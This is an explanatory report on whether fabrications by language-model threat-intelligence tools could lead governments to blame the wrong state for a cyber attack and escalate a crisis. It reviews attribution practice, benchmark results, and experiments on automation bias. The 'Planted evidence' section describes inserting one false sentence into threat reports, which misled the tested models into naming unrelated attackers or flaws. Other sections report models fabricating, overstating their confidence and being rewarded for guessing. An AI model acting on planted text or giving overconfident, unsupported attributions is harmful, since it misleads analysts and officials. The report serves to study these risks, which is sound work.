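# Could false attributions by AI analysis tools escalate cyber crises between states?

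## How governments attribute cyber attacks, and where AI tools come in

In cyber security, attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack on a computer system and on whose behalf. A government needs that judgement before it can respond with an indictment, sanctions or a strike of its own. The judgement draws on threat intelligence, which is collected and analysed information about hackers, their tools and their targets. A single case can yield more of this material than a team can read, and some investigators now use AI analysis tools to work through it. These tools are built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) and summarise, link or interpret intelligence for an analyst.

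AI analysis tools sometimes output specific claims that nothing in their sources supports, known as hallucinations or fabrications. In the days after a serious cyber attack, such a claim could, in principle, lead a government to suspect a state that had nothing to do with it. How realistic this is depends first on how attribution works, because some stages would expose a fabricated claim within minutes and others might never expose it.

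### From a machine to a government

Attributing a cyber attack can mean identifying the machine that launched it, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible (Lin, 2016, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*). Identifying one of these does not by itself identify the next. According to the law article *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it hard to identify the machines, but they still struggle to establish which people, organisations or states bear legal responsibility.

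Rid and Buchanan (2014) interviewed investigators in government and at security firms for *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, which divides attribution into three layers. On the technical layer, investigators work out how the intrusion happened. On the operational layer, they work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and leaders decide who is responsible and why. The order can vary, since a tip from a human source or diplomatic tension may raise suspicion before anyone has examined the logs.

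Technical work usually starts with an indicator, which is a trace of an intrusion. An atomic indicator is a single piece of data, such as an internet address or a domain name. A computed indicator is derived from data. It is typically a file's hash, a short fingerprint that stays the same unless the file changes. A behavioural indicator is a combination of actions, such as sending a certain style of deceptive email to junior staff and then logging in remotely to deliver a certain program. Behavioural indicators can point to a particular adversary, but interpreting them takes more judgement.

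Investigators then add less conclusive clues, such as reused servers, the attackers' working hours, and traces of the developers' language in malware (hostile software). The US prosecutors who indicted five Chinese officers in 2014 noted that the group switched off its control infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, on a schedule that matched working hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy to fake. Planting such evidence to make someone else look responsible is called a false flag.

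One of Rid and Buchanan's cases shows how an investigator can link the traces of an attack to an operator. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike noticed the handle "cpyy" in a series of coordinated breaches. Registration data tied the handle to a named man, whose online photo album had a folder called "office". Its pictures showed military hats and enough of the surroundings for the researcher to identify the building as the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find the evidence convincing, but they note that other leading firms are more sceptical of research into online personas.

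Attributing an attack to a state generally requires sources from outside the victim's network. When spies broke into US defence and research networks in the late 1990s, in a case known as MOONLIGHT MAZE, a military task force added intercepted communications and human sources to the forensic data. It also checked old overhead imagery of suspected buildings for signs that communications equipment had recently been installed. The task force needed this wider set of sources to blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Certainty tends to fall as analysts move from technical questions to political ones. Forensic traces can establish how an intruder got in, but analysts can only form hypotheses about motive, and a large amount of technical detail does not by itself make the political answer more certain.

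The US Director of National Intelligence's *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018) lists much the same evidence. As Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) restates it, investigators look at tradecraft (the attacker's habits and techniques), malware, infrastructure and intent, and also at external sources such as security firms' reports, think-tank analysis and news coverage. They then attach a confidence level, a rating of how good the basis for the judgement is:

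- High confidence means that investigators believe the attribution beyond a reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative.
- Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible.
- Low confidence means that the evidence points to a particular actor across significant gaps in the information.

External sources are written by people outside the agency, so they can bring an AI-generated error into a government's file even if nobody in the agency has used an AI tool.

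Security firms have generally avoided naming states, according to the Congressional Research Service. They instead name a threat actor, a person or group that carries out hostile operations and that researchers have labelled with a number or codename. The Russian firm Kaspersky writes on its research site, Securelist, that technical attribution does not aim at "pointing to a door that law enforcement can then kick down". Government analysts are better placed to identify a group's sponsor because they can see classified intelligence. A finding against a state therefore often depends on linking the incident to a group and then the group to a government.

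### What analysts use AI tools for

The fullest recent account of such a tool at work comes from Talos, the threat-research arm of the networking company Cisco. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) describes how Talos analysed a server that a hacking group had left exposed to the internet. The server held 6,360 files, about 15 gigabytes, including target lists, attack scripts and logs. Conventional software first listed the files, computed their hashes, put timestamps into one format, removed duplicates, and separated confirmed events from unconfirmed results from the attackers' scanning programs. This produced a structured summary of about one megabyte. Language models then used the summary to describe what scripts did, match the attackers' tools to the logs those tools had produced, build timelines and explain why some attacks had failed. Researchers checked the matches against the original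 files.

Chen reports that the models did well at describing and diagnosing, but that conclusions about the group's intent or probable next move needed substantially more human review because the risk of unsupported inference was higher. Rid and Buchanan separate technical from strategic questions at roughly the same point, although Talos arrived at the division for practical reasons. Talos also had the original evidence on its own disks, which a government analyst may not. An analyst who feeds a tool forty reports from other agencies and companies can check the summary against those reports, but cannot check the evidence behind them.

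Analysts can also use the same kind of tool to summarize a week of threat reports, explain a piece of malware, compare a new incident with the known habits of hacking groups, or draft the assessment for their superiors. Someone can check a summary or explanation against the original text, but comparing incidents with groups involves inference that goes beyond the evidence, as Talos found with intent.

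US intelligence agencies are pushing to use more AI. Collins (2026) reports in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered them to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, planned a reorganisation to start in October 2026, with a new mission centre for AI. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reports that the CIA has rebuilt its technology directorates around AI and other new technologies, partly to get more out of the data it holds. In *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech". These plans concern buying and organisation, and they don't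 show how far agencies use language models for attribution. Some of the pressure to adopt AI comes from within the profession. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, written for the agency's own study centre, that the intelligence community could become obsolete without radical change.

Another contributor to that centre, a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin, defines intelligence as delegation in *ai and expertise*: leaders cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect a missile, so they rely on a service to observe and interpret for them. An analyst who relies on a language model delegates part of that work a second time, and the leader may not know.

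### Three kinds of fabrication

Suppose country A is a week into a border dispute with country B when a wiper, malware that destroys data, stops the cranes at a container port in A. An analyst in A's cyber agency asks an AI tool to summarize the port's logs and published reports. The summary could go wrong in three ways that matter for attribution.

The tool could invent an indicator. For example, it could list an internet address as the server that sent the wiper its commands, when that address appears nowhere in the port's logs. The analyst can catch this in seconds by searching those logs for the address. Checking a threat database instead could mislead the analyst, because the address may be real and belong to an older attack by somebody else. The database would then return a match that seems to confirm the claim.

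The tool's output could contain an invented vulnerability. Suppose it attributes the break-in to a flaw in the crane-control software and cites a number for that flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The analyst looks up the number and finds no entry, or an entry for an unrelated product. This check also can't settle the matter if the output describes a zero-day, a flaw that nobody knew of before the attack, because no catalogue entry should exist. Someone then has to test the software.

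The summary could also contain an invented link to a threat actor. For example, it might falsely match the wiper's design and choice of target to a group that several security firms associate with B's military intelligence service. An online search wouldn't expose the error, because the group exists, the reports about it are genuine, and it may well have attacked ports before. If the tool cited a particular report for the match, the analyst can check whether the report supports it. Otherwise the only real test is to redo the comparison from the evidence, which could take a specialist days.

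Even then the answer may be unclear, because researchers partly construct the groups. Rid and Buchanan found that firms and agencies use different methods to decide which incidents belong together, so one team may see a single campaign where another sees two. TrendAI's *threat attribution framework* describes attribution as rarely about a single indicator, and the company's method considers adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim together.

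NotPetya illustrates the difficulty. This destructive program struck Ukraine in June 2017, spread worldwide and caused around $10 billion in damage. *Attribution* (Bendiek and Schulze, 2021), a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, lists seven names that researchers had given the attackers, including Sandworm, Voodoo Bear and TeleBots. At the time, nobody knew whether these names referred to one group or to several that sometimes worked together. Hacking groups also reuse each other's code, so a resemblance between two pieces of malware may only mean that they share a developer. An invented link would be hard to spot among real links this loose. An analyst who finds no record of the link cannot rule it out, because the record may be classified or the link may be new.

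An invented link between an attack and a known group is the hardest kind of fabrication to check, and it does the most to implicate a culprit. An invented address or software flaw mainly affects the explanation of how the attack worked, though an invented address can also do harm if it happens to match infrastructure that such a group has used. A link to a group supplies most of the case against a state, and it is also likely to be one that people expect. Rid and Buchanan describe how investigators who already have a suspect in mind may read thin evidence as confirmation, and country A has a suspect in mind before the cranes have stopped. The published record may push a language model in a similar direction. Most of the attributions in EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, a European database of cyber incidents, point to actors from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. A tool that fills a gap with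 whatever is most common in its training text could easily name one of those four.

### The five steps to harm

Five things must happen in order before a link invented by an AI tool can widen a conflict, and a different body of evidence bears on each.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool outputs a false claim | Tests of AI models on threat-intelligence tasks |
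| 2 | An analyst passes it on | Experiments on whether people catch AI errors |
| 3 | Other people repeat it | Reported cases of AI fabrications reaching officials, such as the Chinese ship incident of 2026 |
| 4 | Leaders believe it | Past attacks blamed on the wrong party; the standards that analysts must meet |
| 5 | Their response leads the other state to escalate | Mathematical models, war games, surveys and records of past disputes |

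At the second step, the main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should raise doubt. At the third step, it is circular reporting, in which several reports repeat one claim and readers mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Governments are exposed to this even without AI. Bendiek and Schulze found that the European Union's ability to attribute attacks depends heavily on intelligence from the United States and the United Kingdom. When the Five Eyes (those two countries with Canada, Australia and New Zealand) blamed Russia for NotPetya, Denmark, Latvia, Sweden and Finland declared their support. Later evidence, including a US indictment of six Russian officers, supported that finding. But governments that back the same accusation may all be relying on a few original sources, so an outsider who counts governments will overestimate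 how much confirmation there has been.

Outsiders are not well placed to catch a mistake at the fourth step. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, reports that when states publicly blame another state, only some of their statements mention evidence or how probable the judgement is, so any checking has to happen mostly inside government, before the announcement.

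Escalation, at the fifth step, means an act that makes a conflict wider or more intense. If Country A retaliated after a wrong attribution, it would believe it was responding to an attack, but Country B, which had not touched the port, would see an unprovoked attack and might retaliate. This would be inadvertent escalation, because A did not expect B to treat its act as escalatory. Most responses to cyber attacks are far less dangerous. The EU's responses have been travel bans and asset freezes. A travel ban on the wrong officer would be unjust, but it would be unlikely to start a war.

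Since all five steps are necessary, the chance of the whole chain is much smaller than the chance of any one step. If, for illustration, one in ten false claims survived each of the last four steps, one in ten thousand would end in escalation. This calculation can understate the overall risk, because the tools may produce a great many claims and the steps are not independent. A crisis makes several steps more likely at once, since analysts check less, officials forward more, and leaders are readier to believe the worst of a rival and to act on it.

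### Why hours matter

Public attribution is usually slow. In the EuRepoC data, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but that figure includes company reports and hackers' claims of responsibility, and some cases have taken 50 months or longer. Official statements and legal charges tend to come later than other attributions. The Five Eyes countries blamed Russia for NotPetya eight months after the attack, and the EU imposed sanctions only in July 2020, three years after it. The EU imposed sanctions in October 2020 for the theft of data from the German parliament in spring 2015.

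Governments can form a view sooner than these delays imply. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service suggested within weeks of the parliament hack that a foreign service was behind it. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2018, a month before the joint statement on NotPetya, that the CIA had already attributed the attack to the Russian military. Governments also wait for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Bendiek and Schulze mention protecting sources and not wanting to inflame a political crisis. Attribution is sometimes quick, as in April 2018, when Dutch officers caught four Russian agents in a hotel car park with equipment in their rental car for hacking the chemical weapons watchdog next door.

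A leader who has to decide within hours would therefore probably get an answer, but a less reliable one. Rid and Buchanan argue that the quality of attribution depends on the time available, and that in serious cases political events may move faster than the investigation. An early answer is likely to carry low or moderate confidence and to have gaps that an invented link to a known group could easily fill.

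Time pressure also affects some checks more than others. An analyst with an hour can still search a log for an address and look up a software flaw, but won't redo the comparison between an attack and a group's past behaviour. That comparison is often the only check that would expose an invented link.

American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution* notes that severe attacks attract more investigators, and that officials who worry about blaming the wrong party take longer to attribute them. AI tools save time by letting analysts start from a short summary instead of opening thousands of files by hand. An agency could use the saved hours to check the most important claims, or to give leaders the faster answer they will ask for in a crisis.

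## Tests of AI models on threat intelligence

Researchers have tested language models on reading finished threat reports, recalling facts about hacking groups and naming the group behind an intrusion, and the models made mistakes on all three tasks. In the one test that sorted mistakes by type, models working from a document rarely invented a name. Far more often they attached a real name to the wrong attack, which is harder for an analyst to notice.

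### Why language models fabricate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their explanation for such errors covers both pretraining and post-training.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit a model to a very large body of text so that it produces similar text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with an easier job, sorting a half-and-half mixture of true and false statements. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter, by accepting each statement to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. They then prove a lower limit on the model's errors:

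error rate of answers ≥ 2 × error rate of sorting − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text. Ordinary pretraining keeps this gap small. The fraction of valid answers over wrong ones is also small when a question has many possible wrong answers. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If a model could sort right birthdays from wrong ones no better than a coin toss, its sorting error would be one half and nearly all its answers would be wrong.

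Sorting works well when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays don't, so a model can get them right only if they appeared often enough in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get wrong the facts that many documents repeat.

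Much of threat intelligence consists of facts that, like birthdays, no rule can predict, such as which server a group rented in March or which software flaw it used against a particular ministry. Hundreds of documents describe a famous group such as Sandworm, while a minor group may appear in a single report. If the argument also applies to threat intelligence, models should be least reliable on obscure groups and recent events.

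The second stage, post-training, is meant to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is asked to name the group behind an intrusion, and its best candidate has a 30 percent chance of being right. Naming that group earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that developers tune for high scores will name a group every time. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

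Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50 percent, the deduction is one point, and an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. With a threshold of 90 percent, the deduction is nine points, and the same answer earns 0.3 − 6.3 = −6 on average. Answering has a better expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is greater than t. Ideally the deduction would match the harm an error does in practice, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs from one use to the next. In attribution during a crisis, a wrong name could do far more harm than no answer.

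This account explains why models fabricate but does not measure how often they do in threat intelligence. It also doesn't imply that fabrication is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never fabricate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database and output "I don't know" to everything else.

### Reading full-length reports

Language models scored well at extracting facts from threat reports in early studies, but the texts in those studies were very short. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, list earlier work with a precision (the share of a tool's answers that are correct) of 83 to 89 percent on inputs of roughly 20 to 106 words. Their own test used 350 reports on campaigns by 86 hacking groups between 2008 and 2020. These reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569.

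Mezzi and colleagues gave each report to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 and asked for the group responsible, the campaign's start date, the software flaws the group exploited and its method of entry. The table gives the range of results across the three models when they had no examples or extra training. Recall is the share of the correct answers that a model found.

| Claim | Precision | Recall |
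|---|---|---|
| Group responsible | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Software flaws exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of entry | 53–68% | 74–83% |

The models therefore got the group wrong in about one report in eight or nine, although nearly all the reports named the right group somewhere in the text. Mezzi and colleagues put this down to the amount of other information in real reports. A report on one attack often mentions other groups that have used the same method, or other methods the same group has used elsewhere, and the models mixed them up. Further training on part of the collection worsened the results for some claims. For example, GPT-4o's precision on the group fell from 87 to 68 percent.

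In another task, the models received only a group's name and description and had to supply other facts from memory. They gave the right country for 70 to 78 percent of the groups. An error here could lead an analyst who had identified the right group to accuse the wrong country. The models did far worse at identifying a group's type, such as criminal gang or state actor. GPT-4o was right for half the groups, and the other two models were right for 2 percent. Gemini's score rose to 54 percent once the prompt included a few examples, so confusion about the labels probably caused much of that failure.

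Mezzi and colleagues also repeated each task ten times, with settings chosen to minimize randomness. Scores varied by at most 2 percentage points when the models read reports and by at most 6 when they worked from memory. This variation is small, though individual answers may have changed more than the average scores did. The researchers still count the inconsistency as a weakness, since an analyst who asks twice could get two different flaws to patch. In attribution, asking again would not expose a mistake that the tool makes every time.

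### Real names attached to the wrong attack

A low score does not show whether the tool invented something or misread it. Qian (2026) examined this in *From Unreliable to Usable*, using the same reports and newer models. Two were inexpensive, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and GPT-6.1-Sol served as a stronger comparison. The models found 81 to 99 percent of the groups, flaws and techniques in the answer key, but only 3 to 34 percent of the items they listed matched it. These figures aren't comparable with those of Mezzi and colleagues, because the key listed only the main items and Qian counted every extra name as an error.

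Qian then sorted a sample of the output by type of failure. An estimated 65.6 percent of the items marked wrong were real names that the report mentioned only as background. Another 19.9 percent did belong to the attack but were missing from the answer key. Only 1.2 percent had no support in the text. That figure is low, but it is a minimum, because Qian's check for support was lenient and AI models rather than people did the labelling. At that rate, a tool that listed ten wrong items per report would list about one unsupported item in every eight reports.

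The background mentions are the greater worry for attribution. A report on the wiper in country A's port might mention, for comparison, an earlier attack by a group tied to country B. If a tool lists that group among those behind the wiper, it creates a link that the report does not support. An analyst who searches the report for the group will find it there, and may take that as confirmation.

Models can make the same kind of mistake with indicators. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks drawn from the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini extracted indicators with a precision of 82 and 85 percent, respectively. In one case, a model presented a commit ID, which labels a version of a program's source code, as the hash of a malicious file. The string did appear in the article, so searching for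 it there would not have exposed the mistake. An analyst would have had to read the surrounding text or look up the hash in a malware database.

In the same test, the models did worse on tasks that required more inference. When they had to match an attacker's behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques, precision dropped to 28 percent for GPT-4o and 35 percent for o3-mini. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, o3-mini scored 4.6 for explaining how an attack had happened and 3.7 for describing who was behind it. GPT-4o scored 3.5 and 1.5. Cisco's Talos team found the same difference between explaining an attack and identifying the attacker when it analysed the hackers' exposed server. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) found that eight models were also weak at judging how serious a threat is. Even after extra training, they scored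 only 0.40 to 0.58 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, sorted failures by cause. They compared model outputs with reference material such as official advisories. People drafted a list of failure types, four language models assigned cases to the types, and people settled the cases on which the models disagreed. The types fall into three families. The percentages are for general-purpose models, and they overlap because one case can involve several failures:

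- Contradictory knowledge (35.9 percent): sources disagree, or an old report conflicts with a newer one, and the model's output becomes unstable or wrong.
- Constrained generalisation (33.7 percent): the attack is new or unlike those in the training data, and the model falls back on familiar patterns.
- Spurious correlation (20.4 percent): two things appear together in reports, and the model treats one as evidence of the other.

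In one of their examples, a security tool called Cyber-Zero combined several intelligence feeds about a single incident and linked the activity to two groups, TA577 and TA551, because the feeds were inconsistent. An analyst who sees two names at least has a warning that something is wrong. If the tool had reported only one, the analyst would not have seen that the feeds disagreed.

Another example comes from the 2023 attacks on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. A model attributed them to Silence, a real group, because of a piece of malware called Truebot, although later evidence pointed only to a different group, Cl0p. The model gave too much weight to a tool that more than one group could use and to early information that later reports superseded. Most of the attribution examples that Meng and colleagues give involve criminal malware, so a mistake in them would not have accused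 a state, but the same error with two state-backed groups could.

### Scores for naming the threat actor

Published scores for naming the threat actor run from about 23 to 89 percent, and much of the spread comes from the tests themselves. In *CYLENS*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on up to 271,570 threat reports. They tested the models on threats that had become public in the two months before the evaluation, which they kept out of the training data. GPT-4o named the actor correctly in 40.3 percent of these cases, and Claude Opus, the weakest model, in 22.6 percent. A version of CyLens with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-4o, scored 83.7 percent. This suggests that specialised training can matter more than size, though the designers were testing their own system.

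Meng and colleagues tested fifteen models on linking activity to an actor. GPT-5 scored 89 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65 percent and the weakest specialised security model scored 41 percent. The gap between GPT-5's 89 percent and GPT-4o's 40 percent is not a reliable measure of progress in one generation, because the two teams used different questions and answer keys.

CTIBench, an early benchmark from 2024, and its 2025 successor AthenaBench both include a task on naming the attacker. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on both, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. CTIBench has a strict score, which counts only the exact name, and a lenient one, which also counts aliases and related groups. AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. Scores differed by up to 70 percentage points depending on the scoring rule. The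 two benchmarks also ranked the models very differently, with an agreement of 0.24, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

Some of the scoring problems are plain mistakes. Another CTIBench task excluded unreadable answers from scoring, so a model that gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, scored 100 percent. Berriche and colleagues also checked 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key and found that the key was wrong on 238 of them.

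Aliases account for part of the spread. Qian found 26 aliases that belonged to more than one group in the collection that Mezzi and colleagues used. Many apparent errors were correct answers under another name, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's precision in identifying groups rose from 39 to 57 percent once Qian counted equivalent names as the same answer.

For a government, how serious an attribution error is depends on which state it implicates. A tool that confuses two units of the same country's intelligence services has still identified the right state. *AURA* (2025), which describes cooperating AI agents for attribution, scores answers by nation as well as by group. It also counts the two most plausible groups, because different groups often behave alike. The score by nation comes closest to measuring the risk of blaming the wrong country, but few of the other tests report one.

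Tests can also penalize cautious answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues about Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, the expected answer was the botnet Mirai. OpenAI's o1 described the attacker as an "outside attacker", which they treat as a failure of attribution. The answer does fail to identify the attacker, but no state would retaliate against an unnamed outsider. Training a model to do better on this test would reward it for naming somebody, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

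| Test | What the model had to do | Result | What a wrong answer could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzi and colleagues | Find the responsible group in a report | 87–89% correct | Usually another group in the same report |
| Mezzi and colleagues | Give a group's country from memory | 70–78% correct | Another real country |
| Liu and colleagues | Name the actor behind a new threat | GPT-4o 40%, CyLens-8B 84% | A wrong group or a vague answer |
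| Meng and colleagues | Link activity to an actor | 41–89% correct | Not separated |
| Qian | List the groups involved in an attack | 28–34% of listed groups matched the key | Mostly a real group from the background |

Only Qian separates invented names from wrong choices among real ones, and it tests models on reading text that usually contains the right answer. No test has measured how often a model invents a group or a link when it works from raw evidence or from memory.

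### False claims about software flaws

Models do especially badly on software flaws when they have no document to work from. When Mezzi and colleagues asked which flaws a given group had exploited, only 10 to 21 percent of the CVE numbers the models supplied matched the record. The test does not show whether each of the other numbers was invented or referred to a real flaw exploited by a different group or in a campaign outside the collection.

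When models have a report to read, the CVE numbers they list are nearly always real. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15.1 per report where the answer key had at most two, but 99.8 percent of its wrong numbers appeared in the report. Meng and colleagues describe how this can be misleading. A threat report mentioned a flaw known as PrintNightmare, which Microsoft had listed with many others in a monthly security bulletin. GPT-5 inferred that attackers had exploited all the other flaws in the bulletin in the same campaign.

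A search of the CVE catalogue would not catch these errors, because the entries exist and describe real flaws in real products. The immediate result is that engineers patch the wrong software and leave the actual flaw unpatched. Errors about flaws and errors about groups can also reinforce each other. CyLens, for instance, identifies the likely group first and uses that answer when it looks for the flaws involved. If the group is wrong, the tool may list flaws that the wrong group is known for exploiting, and an analyst could mistake them for independent evidence against that group.

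### Confidence scores

Many tools attach a confidence score to each answer, which is not the same as an intelligence analyst's confidence level. Mezzi and colleagues calculated scores for GPT-4o from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answers, then measured the average gap between those scores and its actual accuracy. The gap was 16 percentage points for the responsible group, 28 for software flaws, and 45 for a group's type when the model recalled it from memory.

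Qian asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, as an analyst using a chatbot might. Their average confidence ranged from 80 to more than 90, but only 5 to 32 percent of their answers were correct by Qian's strict count. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better than the cheaper models. Over 97 percent of the scores fell between 80 and 100, so the scores were little help in telling good answers from bad ones.

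Running the same request five times and counting how often each name recurred gave a better signal. When Qian kept only the 30 percent of answers that recurred most, precision rose by more than 10 percentage points for groups, flaws and techniques. But 11 of the first 13 answers in the ranking of groups were real names tied to the wrong attack, a weakness that matters for attribution. A group that a report mentions repeatedly as background will tend to recur in every run. An analyst who sees "95" beside a group's name, or the same name in all five runs, has learned little about whether that group carried out the attack.

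### Planted evidence

An attacker who knows that analysts use AI tools could try to mislead the tools as well as the analysts. To test how easily this might work, Qian added one false sentence to reports on 45 attacks. When the sentence named an unrelated organisation as the attacker, DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the claim in 73.3 percent of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 95.6 percent. When it tied an unrelated software flaw to the attack, the rates were 95.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 100 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sometimes linked such a flaw to the attack even when the added sentence stated that the two were unrelated.

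A sentence retracting a correct finding also made the models drop the real flaw in 34.1 and 76.2 percent of cases. The models' stated confidence was about as high for false flaws as for real ones.

These results show that the models did not weigh one added sentence against the rest of the report. They do not show that the models are more easily misled than analysts, because a person who had only the altered report might also believe it. Qian ran this part of the test only on the two inexpensive models, and the added sentences were artificial.

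Models also have trouble detecting traditional false flags. On a detection task by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.68 out of 1, well below its score for naming actors, and most other models scored between 0.43 and 0.67. The team separately recorded failures in which attackers had deliberately reused another operation's indicators. These were uncommon, at 2.8 percent for general-purpose models, but the cases came from existing benchmarks and reports and were not designed to fool an AI tool.

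Planted evidence could be particularly damaging if several agencies relied on similar tools. Each might give a model the same altered report and be told the same wrong group was responsible, which would be another way for circular reporting to occur. In Qian's test, the two models, which came from different companies, reproduced the false flaws equally often across repeated runs.

### How far the results apply to a crisis

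The tests use public material, much of it old, and no classified intelligence. Mezzi and colleagues and Qian both used reports on attacks up to about 2020. Current models may well have been trained on those reports, an advantage they would not have with a new attack. A government analyst would also have intercepted communications and other secret sources, which might expose a false link or give a tool more material to confuse.

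Some of the models are also out of date. GPT-4o, which appears in several of the studies, is far behind the systems an agency could buy now. But better models do not automatically remove the errors. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.684 out of 1 on naming groups in Qian's test, and the much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.675, a difference too small to be meaningful. Qian's explanation is that the models rarely invent names but often fail to work out which names belong to the attack. If so, better factual recall would not help much.

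A larger limitation is that in most of these tests, somebody had already worked out who was responsible, and the model had to find the answer in a written report. In the first days of a crisis, no such report exists. The analyst has logs, fragments of malware, and early accounts that contradict one another or turn out to be wrong, and the attack may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Contradictory sources and unfamiliar attacks were behind the two largest categories of failure that Meng and colleagues found. Error rates in a real crisis could therefore be higher than on finished reports, but no test has yet examined a model, or an analyst using one, under those conditions.

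## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

People catch most of an AI tool's errors when they can see the evidence and have the skill to judge it. When they have only the text, even experienced security staff do no better than chance. An invented link between an attack and a hacking group is closer to the second situation, because the evidence that would expose it is often in another organisation's files. The published experiments cover related tasks, such as identifying aircraft, judging threat reports and checking facts taken from articles, but not this exact case.

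### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

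People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. They did so 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who were worse at the task also switched more often after AI advice, with a rate above 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong and 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

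Some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so not every switch was a mistake. Many participants also could not check the advice. During practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, civilians had an estimated 18.2 percent chance of following it and cadets had an 8.3 percent chance. The paper's headline rates, 9.0 and 3.9 percent, are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.

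The cadets' training may explain their better result, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Relying on such a description is sensible if it is accurate, but it could mislead the cadets if the tool overstates its confidence, as the models in Qian's tests did.

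According to Kahn and colleagues, both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the paper's count seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. If 702 civilians played five easy rounds each and got AI advice in 45 percent of them, they got advice in about 1,580 rounds, almost exactly the paper's count of 1,592.

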